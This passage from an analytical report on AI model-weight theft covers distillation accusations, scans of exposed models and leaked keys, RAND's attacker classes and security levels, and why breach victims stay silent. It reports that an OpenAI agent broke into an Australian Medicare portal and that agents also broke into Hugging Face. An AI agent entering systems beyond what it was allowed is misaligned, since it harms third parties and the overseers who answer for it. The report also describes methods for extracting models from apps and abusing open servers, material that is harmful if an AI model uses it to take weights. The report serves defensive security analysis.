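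Some of the counted exchanges may have had purposes other than copying. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure, and that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' questions to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* treats all 23 million of Moonshot's exchanges as forwarded questions. That is probably a misreading, because even three months at Infobae's rate would come to fewer than three million.

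Even a perfect count of the requests would not show what the copier did with the answers. Anyone can download the weights of many Qwen and Kimi models, but comparing weights cannot detect distillation. A similar style is also weak evidence, because so much text on the web now comes from AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that when the White House accused Moonshot over its new Kimi K3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Outsiders had little chance of telling either, since they lacked OpenAI's logs.

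The government advisory makes the accusations somewhat more credible, because the agencies can draw on intelligence that companies lack. The agencies did not simply repeat Anthropic's findings, since they named StepFun, which Anthropic did not, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic named. They may still have relied on other American developers, because the advisory also covers OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models.

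Several Chinese companies very likely used Claude on a large scale against Anthropic's rules. It is far less certain how much this improved their models. Anthropic attributes their progress "in significant part" to American models, while Xataka mentions experts who doubt that distillation alone explains it. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February count would amount to only 300 million tokens at 2,000 tokens each, which is hard to reconcile with distillation being the core of its strategy. But DeepSeek may have made many more requests that Anthropic missed, or got its data from other developers' models.

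### Why companies publicise distillation

A developer can report distillation without admitting that anyone broke into its servers. The copier was a customer, though a dishonest one, and no other customer lost any data. The accusation also suggests that the model is worth copying and offers an explanation for how a competitor succeeded at low cost.

It also supports requests to the government. In February, Anthropic argued that Chinese progress looked like evidence that export controls on chips had failed only because the public did not know how much of that progress came from American models. It wrote that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthened the case for controls, which Anthropic had long supported. That argument depends on how much the Chinese models gained, which the counts do not show. OpenAI's letter went to a committee concerned with competition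 from China, and Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba shortly before a Senate hearing on AI.

Publicity has some drawbacks. Osmonbekov asked what the Alibaba campaign meant for investors if competitors could copy a leading model so easily. Xataka pointed out that Anthropic must watch its users closely to find such campaigns. In March, Anthropic had secretly begun checking for signs such as Chinese time zones, and it stopped after a researcher found out. Google reported more distillation attacks in late 2025 without naming anyone, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

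An accusation of distillation can be true even if it benefits the company making it. But it reveals little that the company would prefer to hide, unlike Mercor's admission that an intruder had downloaded its data.

The publicity distillation gets is therefore a poor guide to how often anyone steals weights. Anthropic told senators about Alibaba's April-to-June campaign before the end of June, while OpenAI's 2023 breach did not become public until the following year.

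## Studies of how easily models and data could be taken

Researchers can study the risk of theft without relying on victims' reports. They can count the models, access keys and servers that are open to strangers, or ask security experts what kind of attacker could break into an AI company. Such studies measure opportunities for theft but do not establish that any theft occurred. The counts also provide little information about closed frontier models, because outsiders cannot scan the internal networks where developers keep them.

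### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps run a small model on the phone, for example to recognise a face or read a bank card. This lets the app work offline and keeps the user's photos private, but the developer has to send every user a copy of the weights.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how many developers protected the models stored in their phone apps. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and wrote a program that searched each one for machine-learning software and model files. The program found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, then checked for encryption by measuring how random each file looked, since encryption makes data look almost perfectly random. In 602 of these apps, or 41 percent, the developers had not encrypted the models at all, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

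Encryption did not always protect models, because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models and copied the decrypted models from the phone's memory, using methods they call unsophisticated. They report a success rate of 66 percent for protected apps, which presumably covers only the apps they ran. They also report a rate of 43 percent for all apps with protected models, because 18 different models they extracted appeared in 347 of those apps. The 18 models were in so many apps because suppliers such as SenseTime and Face++ sell the same model to many app developers.

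The total of 1,468 apps is probably too low. In a test on 219 apps that did contain machine learning, the program missed 30.

The study is six years old, but newer work has found similar results. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models, and a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83 percent). More advanced methods of accessing protected models worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps, so Sun and colleagues' success with encrypted models may not extend to every app.

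Apple's own models take more effort to collect. According to *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Apple devices contain hundreds of models that sort text messages, rank contacts and analyse photos in the background. Extracting them with a program requires either Apple's firmware files or a device with its restrictions removed, a requirement that would stop a casual user but not a competitor.

All these developers had chosen to give customers the weights, as Douyin's operator did with its comic-book filter. Developers of large closed models sometimes give a customer the weights too, which is how Mistral lost control of miqu.

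### Access keys in public code

Programs log in to other services with access keys, which work like passwords. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in code they publish on GitHub, where anyone can read them.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, counts them every year. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), programmers added 28.65 million new keys and other secrets to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. The number of commits (saved changes to code) grew by 43 percent over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about six percent.

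GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 exposed keys for AI services in 2025, 81 percent more than the year before. The number of keys grew faster than the amount of code around them. Most of these keys would probably let a thief use a model at someone else's expense, but few would let the thief download its weights.

Wiz's *Exposure Report* covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz, which sells security products, searched GitHub for the companies' keys in their current code, old versions, deleted copies, and the personal projects of employees and other contributors. Wiz reported confirmed leaks at 65 percent of the companies.

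News reports differ on what the 65 percent refers to. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* applies it to all fifty companies, while SecurityWeek applies it only to those with a presence on GitHub. SecurityWeek is almost certainly right, since 65 percent of fifty would be 32.5 companies.

The 65 percent also includes companies that leaked very different keys, some for Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and others for Weights & Biases, where developers keep records of their training runs. Wiz counted a company as leaking if it found a single key of any kind, so the figure is not the share of companies whose models a stranger could have copied. A Wiz researcher quoted in ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* said only that some of the leaks "could have exposed organizational structures, training data, or even private models".

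The most serious example is a key to Hugging Face that an unnamed AI company had left in a deleted copy of a code project. The key gave access to nearly 1,000 private models, according to SC Media's *Study*. There is no public evidence that anyone used it to take the models' weights. The number of models is also a poor measure of their value, because a company can easily save hundreds of versions of one model while training it.

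The amount of public code a company had did not reliably predict whether it had leaked keys. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one company with 14 members and no public projects had leaked keys, while another with 60 public projects had leaked none. ITPro reports that some companies also had no proper channel for Wiz to warn them. Without a warning, a company may leave a key working long after an outsider has found it.

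### Model servers that anyone can use

Ollama is a free program for running models on a user's own computer, and it does not ask for a password. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. But the official instructions for running it in Docker, a popular way of packaging software, open it to the network, and so do many tutorials. Strangers can then use it over the internet unless a firewall blocks them.

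Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, counted these open servers daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. Each day they tried every address in IPv4, the older but still common internet address system, and recorded which ones answered as Ollama does. The collection failed on three days. The daily count averaged 13,254 and rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses answered this way, about a quarter of them on only one day and about a tenth on at least ninety days.

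Industry scans have reported more than 175,000 exposed installations, about thirteen times the daily average that Xu and colleagues measured. That number would make sense as a total collected over many months, but readers could easily mistake it for the number exposed at any one time. Even the 152,137 addresses represent fewer machines than that, because a server can change its address and be counted twice.

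Owners rarely patched these servers. Xu and colleagues tracked five known security flaws and found that fewer than three percent of the affected addresses were upgraded to a safe version.

A stranger could run, add, copy or delete the models on an open server. But people mostly use Ollama for open-weight models, so only a company's own fine-tuned versions would be worth taking. The scan recorded the models' names, but names are not enough to tell whether the weights are private, so it is unclear whether the servers held any such versions.

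Criminals appear to look for open servers. The security vendor Symantec set up a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service that received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Most senders were looking for models to use, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. One group sent the decoy instructions for planning break-ins and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Like other LLMjackers, these intruders wanted free computing power and apparently had no interest in the weights.

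### Five classes of attacker

For frontier models, the best public studies rely on expert judgement instead of scans. In 2024 RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised programs, stealing passwords, and defeating or avoiding access controls. The other five cover physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other unusual routes to data, and the use of people through bribery, extortion or planted employees. The list also includes distillation, although it doesn't copy the weights.

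RAND then defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and a security level to match each. A developer at security level 3 could probably stop attackers up to OC3. Each level includes the measures of all lower levels.

| Class | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation (up to) | Examples of what the matching level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access logs; a second proof of identity at login |
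| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| OC3 | Criminal gangs; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | A programme against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
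| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

Insiders have far less money and skill than criminal gangs, but they are in the same class because they already have access and defending against them costs about as much.

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. It wrote that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a problem for a company that sells online access to its model, because the model has to be connected to customers in some way.

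### How RAND judged what is feasible

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, security specialists from industry and 14 people working at frontier AI companies. It listed an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world. Without such evidence, it listed the attack if several experts knew of unpublished cases or a majority thought the attack was likely to emerge.

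Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. The intrusion at the password company LastPass began through a flaw in a program on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. In the Operation Aurora attack, intruders used deceptive messages to take trade secrets from Google and other American companies. These cases are good evidence that large, competent companies can lose secrets to such methods, but weaker evidence about weights, which are harder to remove than documents.

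The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a mathematical average.

The scores can't be converted into a probability that someone will steal a model. They are for attacks on an average technology company with security level 1, so they probably overstate the danger to a better-protected developer. An attack also counts as successful if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a theft may take several successful attacks. If it takes three and each has an even chance of success, the theft succeeds one time in eight. But a score describes a single operation, and a valuable model may attract many. If each of twenty independent attempts has a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds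 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Nobody outside the developers and the intelligence services knows how many attempts there are.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, but disagreed much more about states. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The judgements are therefore least reliable for the attackers most likely to want a frontier model. RAND suspected its assessments were too low, partly because the most advanced attacks are the least likely to become known.

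The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought such limits would work very well without disrupting normal use, while opponents expected them to fail and to disrupt it. Researchers have also questioned whether the large size of weights protects them from theft.

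RAND is a non-profit organisation, but Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular can expect more business if developers take the report's warnings seriously. The interviewees from AI companies may have been biased in the opposite direction, since they would have had to work under the strictest measures.

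### What level developers have reached

Outsiders can use RAND's levels to ask how safe a developer's weights are, but RAND did not grade individual companies. In 2024, many of its experts believed that organisations already used many of the measures, especially those in the lower levels. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who had their own framework for algorithmic insights, wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in its lower levels. Both statements are vague, and neither shows that any developer could keep out a leading state.

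A developer's claim to have reached a certain level would be hard to check. RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a formal standard, and a company could leave some out and argue that it had achieved the same protection another way. Companies also have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private.

Actual thefts give limited evidence of how well companies protect their models and data. Linwei Ding, an insider and so an OC3 attacker in RAND's terms, copied Google's documents for almost a year. RAND's security level 3 is meant to stop such attackers, and Google's protection of those documents did not stop him. But Google may have guarded its weights much better than its documents, and even a level 3 system would only "likely" stop such an attack.

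### Protecting methods as well as weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's second framework, which covers documents like those Ding took, on 20 July 2026. It keeps the first framework's five classes of attacker and nine categories but lists 44 attack vectors against algorithmic insights. Six are new, including risks from former employees and getting someone to reveal an insight in conversation.

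The framework is based on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Twenty experts took part, half of them in person. They considered several attacks feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Such attacks exploit, for example, leaked passwords, badly configured systems or compromised free software. Ten months after the workshop, intruders reached Mercor through a compromised version of a free library. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give away too much at a conference or a party without meaning any harm.

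Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked the experts for yes-or-no judgements on each attack and converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore mainly reflects how many experts thought an attack feasible, rather than how often it works. With only twenty experts, a few different answers could change a score noticeably.

The main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people or computers hold all of it. At level 2, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may know what, and level 4 separates the groups by encryption, so that even a planted employee could reach only one area. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas or work on the protected insights from home. The proposed measures also include living quarters on site.

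A developer could aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. The higher levels are probably harder to accept for insights, because researchers need to talk to each other to make progress, while few of them need to copy a file of weights. Experts with a background in intelligence mostly considered measures such as soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were necessary or worth the cost.

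## Why victims stay silent

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of how the company designs its AI. Executives told employees at a staff meeting that April. The public learned of the theft on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times published an account from two people who knew about it.

A company that has announced no theft may be keeping quiet, as OpenAI did, or may not know that anything was stolen, and outsiders cannot tell which.

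### OpenAI's break-in of 2023

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes how the hacker took material from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the theft involved algorithmic insights but no weights. Outsiders don't know what the employees had written on the forum, so they can't judge how much the material would have helped a competitor.

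According to the two sources, OpenAI's executives did not make the breach public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also thought the theft posed no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private person who had "no known ties" to another country's government. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency.

The point about customers has some merit, since no customer had to change a password or watch a bank account. The belief about the hacker is a weaker reason. "No known ties" depends on how thoroughly someone has looked, and the FBI can trace people in ways that a company can't. A private individual can also sell what he has taken. Still, many people in the industry thought at the time that stolen AI technology would do limited harm. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the newspaper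 in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful in someone else's hands.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI systems, disagreed. After the break-in, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the dismissal was politically motivated, while OpenAI said his concerns had not led to it.

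Accounts differ on the official reason for Aschenbrenner's firing. In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, he says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. This disagreement has little bearing on the break-in, which OpenAI did not dispute in the comments that the New York Times printed. The newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time.

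The break-in at OpenAI went undisclosed to the public for at least fourteen months, counted from the staff meeting. Exactly when OpenAI discovered it is not public. The story might never have come out if the executives had told only the board and a few security engineers. A company that discovered a theft of weights would have good reason to tell as few people.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

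A more recent incident offers evidence of how an AI company handles embarrassing news, though in this case the company was responsible for the intruder. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without supervision, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The table gives all dates except the last in Australian time.

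| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August at the latest | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | at least 29 |
| The agency reads the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
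| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 4 |
| The prime minister announces it in New York | 23 September | 4 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent* counts one more day between the break-in and the email because it dates the break-in to 18 June, the date in California at the time.

The agent saw aggregate health statistics, program files and internal file names, but none of this was a theft of weights. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The dates are evidence of how OpenAI tends to report incidents, but not of how well it guards its models.

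OpenAI's security team found the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company then waited about four weeks to tell the website's owner. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI explained the delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". Its email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which attracts hoaxes and was opened by staff once a day.

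On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports, but left out the Australian incident. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts incidents affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. This makes some sense, because an early announcement could have told other hackers about a flaw that the agency had not yet fixed. But it does not explain why OpenAI took four weeks to notify the agency, which could not begin to fix the flaw until then. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

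The victim, the agency itself, was in no hurry to publish either. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was about to report the incident publicly. The agency's head of information security replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. His team was still searching the logs and repairing the code, which is a good reason to wait, but an internal briefing that day also discussed media coverage.

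The victim disclosed the break-in only twelve days after learning of it. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, disclosed the intrusion the same week it noticed.

### How a theft can go unnoticed

A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has to notice the copying itself, which can look like ordinary work. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the beginning of this report, serves its model from 500 machines and restarts each one weekly. Every restart reads the complete weights from storage, so a thief with a valid password would add one read to the usual 26,000 a year. Larkfield could spot the extra read if it came from an unfamiliar machine or at an odd hour, but only if somebody had set up an alert for that.

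Logs also have gaps, because companies record activity on only some systems and delete old records to save money on storage. If Larkfield keeps its logs for a year and first suspects a theft after nineteen months, the time Google needed in the Ding case, it will have already deleted the entries from the day of the copying. It may then know that a copy exists, but not who made it or whether the thief took anything else.

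Even complete logs are of little use if nobody reads them. OpenAI had traces of the Medicare intrusion for up to 54 days before its security team documented it, and Google had traces of Ding's uploads for much longer.

Many victims learn of a theft from somebody else. When the American retailer Target lost the details of about 40 million payment cards in 2013, card companies and customers revealed the breach before Target did. Card theft gets noticed because the thief has to use the cards, and each fraudulent purchase appears on somebody's statement. Someone who runs stolen weights on his own servers leaves no such evidence for the developer or its customers to see, unless he publishes the files or sells a service that closely resembles the original.

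The usual statistics on breach detection are of little use for understanding thefts that go unnoticed. *Average Canadian data breach costs and detection times are rising* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports IBM's finding that Canadian companies are taking longer to detect breaches. IBM sells security products, so it gains from bad news. Its average can also include only breaches that were eventually detected. It leaves out a theft that nobody has noticed after five years, though such a theft should raise the average more than any other.

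### What a company risks by speaking

A company that discovers a theft has several reasons not to disclose it. Customers may leave, as Meta did after the breach at Mercor. Other criminals may try the same method before the company has blocked it. A developer that has publicly called its model too dangerous to release would also have to explain why it failed to prevent the theft, presumably to a government already considering stricter rules.

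Fear of lawsuits may be the most important reason. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of their own work, three accounting researchers write that companies probably stay silent to avoid litigation, because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. The companies themselves usually justify their silence by calling an attack immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors. Mercor's breach led to several lawsuits within a month.

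In their data, companies in high-tech industries, which investors sue more often, were more likely to announce attacks than to hide them. This seems to point the other way, but both observations can be right. Disclosing an attack almost certainly brings lawsuits. Hiding one brings them only if it comes out, but then the company may also have to answer for the concealment. Silence is therefore attractive when discovery is unlikely, but a bad gamble for a company that expects to be caught and sued. The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that technology companies may be better at finding and fixing breaches.

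It is easy to overstate how much victims have to fear from investors. Tosun studied companies whose first hack became public in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* and found that share prices fell and trading rose, but only briefly. He connects the reaction with a burst of attention also visible in Google searches. The attacks affected the companies' policies for up to five years.

A theft of weights is also easier to hide than a theft of customers' data. If a hospital's records are stolen, thousands of patients have an interest in knowing, whereas the main victim of a weight theft is the developer itself. The theft may also endanger other people if the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a bank, but none of them will receive a notice that they could show to a journalist.

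### Good reasons to wait

Victims sometimes have good reasons to stay silent. Announcing a flaw before repairing it makes it easier for others to exploit. Sony gave this explanation for its short delay in disclosing the 2011 breach of 77 million PlayStation Network accounts. Investigators may also want a thief to keep believing he is safe, since he might otherwise delete his copy or leave the country. A developer that announces the theft of its weights also confirms to the thief and any potential buyers that the files are genuine.

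An early statement may also be wrong, as Fireworks' first announcement was. Customers would have been better off if the company had waited to make a more accurate statement, or had admitted early on how little it knew.

All of these reasons get weaker with time, because a company can usually repair a flaw within days or weeks and investigations end. Most of them also don't justify withholding a confidential report from the police or a quiet warning from other developers at risk. OpenAI's silence towards the FBI in 2023 is therefore harder to defend than its silence towards the press.

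### What share prices reveal about hidden attacks

Nobody can count hidden attacks directly, but some come out later. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) uses these to study what companies hide, in a sample of 276 attacks on 156 American listed companies from 2010 to 2015. In 143 cases, the company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider exposed the attack. In the remaining 86, outsiders reported an attack and the company called it immaterial or did not respond.

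The researchers measured how each company's share price moved relative to the market, starting one trading day before the news. They also compared two other measures of how severe the attacks were.

| | Announced by the company | Hidden, then exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Share price after 3 trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
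| Damage as a share of the company's market value | 0.62% (19 cases) | 1.81% (13 cases) |

The falls after announced attacks were small enough that they may be due to chance, while those after hidden attacks were too large for that. Hidden attacks also appeared more severe and more damaging, but this is less certain, because differences of that size would turn up about one time in ten even if hidden attacks were no worse than announced ones.

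Amir and his colleagues explain the pattern with a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985. Investors know that some quiet companies are hiding bad news, so they value every quiet company a little lower. The discount equals the chance that a quiet company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from a hidden attack. Disclosing an attack replaces this discount with the actual damage, so an executive who cares about the share price will announce attacks that cost less than the discount and hide those that cost more.

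By a rough estimate, investors must see a 40 percent chance that a company is hiding an attack before it will disclose one. Announced attacks cost 0.72 percent of the share price on average. If their damage is spread evenly between zero and some limit, the limit is twice the average, or 1.44 percent. Hidden attacks cost 3.56 percent on average, so when investors see a 40 percent chance of one, they discount a silent company's shares by about 1.44 percent (0.40 × 3.56). If they are less suspicious than that, the company loses less by hiding an attack that costs 1.44 percent than by announcing it. The estimate is uncertain, since it could be as low as 20 percent without the assumption of even spread and is 69 percent with the companies' own damage figures.

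The share prices may also show that investors were punishing the concealment as well as the attack. Among the 38 companies that published a figure for the damage, those that had hidden the attack lost about 2.3 percentage points more in the first days than the damage explained, although the estimate is weak because there were so few cases. The researchers tried to separate the two effects using differences between state laws. The estimated effect of hiding was positive over the short period and negative over the longer one, which leaves the question open.

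Companies seem to be hurt when someone else exposes the attack. Twenty companies waited two weeks or more and then announced the attack themselves, and their shares did no worse than those of companies that disclosed promptly. But when outsiders exposed an attack that the company had known about for more than two weeks, its shares fell by an average of 4.83 percent over the following month. A company that is sure nobody else will find out has little to fear from the stock market, and a developer whose weights have been copied to a foreign government's servers may often be in that position.

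Companies with weaker corporate governance and fewer financial analysts following them hid attacks more often. Companies whose top executives held a lot of stock relative to their salaries hid 33 percent of attacks in this comparison, while the others hid 23 percent. State law also seems to have made a difference. Companies incorporated in states that require a report to the attorney general about certain breaches hid 11.8 percent of attacks, compared with 19 percent for those incorporated elsewhere. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that executives were also less likely to trade on their knowledge of an attack when state law clearly required disclosure.

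It is unclear how far these findings apply to stolen weights. The data are more than ten years old and cover listed companies, whereas OpenAI was privately owned in 2023 and had no daily share price to protect. About three quarters of the attacks exposed confidential information such as passwords, card numbers and medical records. Thefts of intellectual property are in a much smaller group of 58, which also includes attacks that put websites out of service, so the study has no separate result for stolen trade secrets. The 47 hidden attacks also include only those that later became public. Attacks that stayed secret may have been better concealed or less serious, and there is no way to tell which from the study.

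### How many breaches companies report

Official surveys ask companies about breaches in confidence. The newest large one is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT, the British government's department for science and technology. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of those that had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, 40 percent had reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the company.

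Among businesses that told someone other than an IT provider or a parent company, the most common choice was a bank or card company, at 26 percent. Six percent told the police, 5 percent told their customers, and only 2 percent told the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law. If this group made up at most 40 percent of the total, the police heard about no more than two or three in every hundred of these incidents.

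Most of the unreported incidents in the survey were minor, so it does not show that companies also hide 60 percent of serious thefts. Half of the affected businesses had experienced nothing worse than phishing (deceptive messages that try to get a password or a payment), and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was zero pounds. Of the businesses that made no report, 72 percent said the incident was not significant enough, and another 10 percent did not know whom to tell.

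In interviews that accompanied the survey, organisations said they reported incidents mainly when they lost personal data or a large amount of money. A theft of weights may involve neither. It exposes no customer records and causes no immediate financial loss, even if the stolen files cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Organisations also used informal definitions of what was serious enough to report, which allows the sort of reasoning that OpenAI's executives used in 2023.

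DSIT warns that its figures include only attacks that organisations had identified and were willing to mention. A company that has hidden a theft from its investors may also hide it from an interviewer.

Figures from other countries are hard to compare with these. Statistics Canada found that cyber security incidents affected 16 percent of Canadian businesses in 2023, while the British survey gives 43 percent for 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the surveys count, as the British one includes attempts that did no harm. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimates that victims report 5 to 10 percent of fraud, according to Head Topics' *Cybercrime shifts to con jobs as small businesses lose millions to payment*. But this is a guess, and it concerns fraud against people and businesses in general.

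Security vendors also publish surveys about "AI incidents", which need more caution than the official ones. The vendors sell protection against these incidents, and they may have drawn respondents from their own customers or from people already worried about the subject. The term can also cover an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. Even a well-run survey of a thousand ordinary companies would provide almost no information about stolen frontier models, since hardly any of those companies would have one.

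### How many thefts could stay hidden

The lack of public cases is stronger evidence that thefts are rare if developers detect and disclose a larger share of them. Suppose developers detect 30 percent of weight thefts and disclose 20 percent of those they detect. Each theft then has a 6 percent chance (0.30 × 0.20) of becoming public and a 94 percent chance of staying hidden. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 54 percent for ten thefts (0.94¹⁰) and about 5 percent for fifty (0.94⁵⁰).

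Both starting values are invented, because nobody has measured either for weights. Amir and colleagues provide a rough comparison for the share of detected thefts that become public. They divided the number of publicly known breaches in each industry by the number that security companies had recorded, mostly without naming the victim. About 38 percent were publicly known in the information industry, roughly eight times the average rate, which puts the average near 5 percent. The assumed 20 percent lies between the two. The first three rows of the table use these values for disclosure, and the last two change the share of thefts that developers detect. The last column gives the number of thefts at which the chance of hearing nothing drops below 5 percent.

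| Detected | Disclosed if detected | Each theft becomes public | No public case after 10 thefts | No public case after 50 thefts | Thefts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 86% | 47% | 199 |
| 30% | 20% | 6% | 54% | 5% | 49 |
| 30% | 38% | 11.4% | 30% | 0.2% | 25 |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 82% | 36% | 149 |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 28% | 0.2% | 24 |

The share of thefts that becomes public is the share that developers detect multiplied by the share of those that they disclose, so doubling either one has the same effect on the public record.

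The calculation leaves out leaks by employees, which is how the public learned of OpenAI's 2023 break-in. If employees reveal one in ten of the thefts that their company detects but hides, the chance that the public learns of any given theft rises from 6 to 8.4 percent, and the chance that it hears of none after ten thefts falls from 54 to 42 percent.

The assumption that each theft becomes public independently of the others matters far more, and it is probably false. A single intelligence service might carry out many of the thefts with the same methods, and those thefts would then tend to stay hidden together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that each theft has a 12 percent chance of becoming public, and a 50 percent chance that the thieves are so good that no theft ever does. The average chance of a theft becoming public is still 6 percent. But the chance of hearing nothing after fifty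 thefts is now about 50 percent instead of 5, because in the second case none would become public however many there were.

Hearing of no thefts is still evidence that none occurred, but its strength depends on how many thefts the alternative assumes. If no thefts and ten thefts initially seem equally likely, hearing of none raises the probability of no thefts to about 65 percent under the original assumptions. If the alternative is fifty thefts, the probability rises to about 96 percent. With the lowest disclosure rate in the table, these figures fall to 54 and 68 percent.

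Delays in detection and disclosure further weaken the evidence for recent years. Suppose someone copied a model's weights in January 2025. If detection took nineteen months, as in the Ding case, and disclosure took another fourteen, the shortest it could have taken in OpenAI's case, the public would hear about the theft in October 2027. These two cases may not be typical.

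## What the law makes companies report, and to whom

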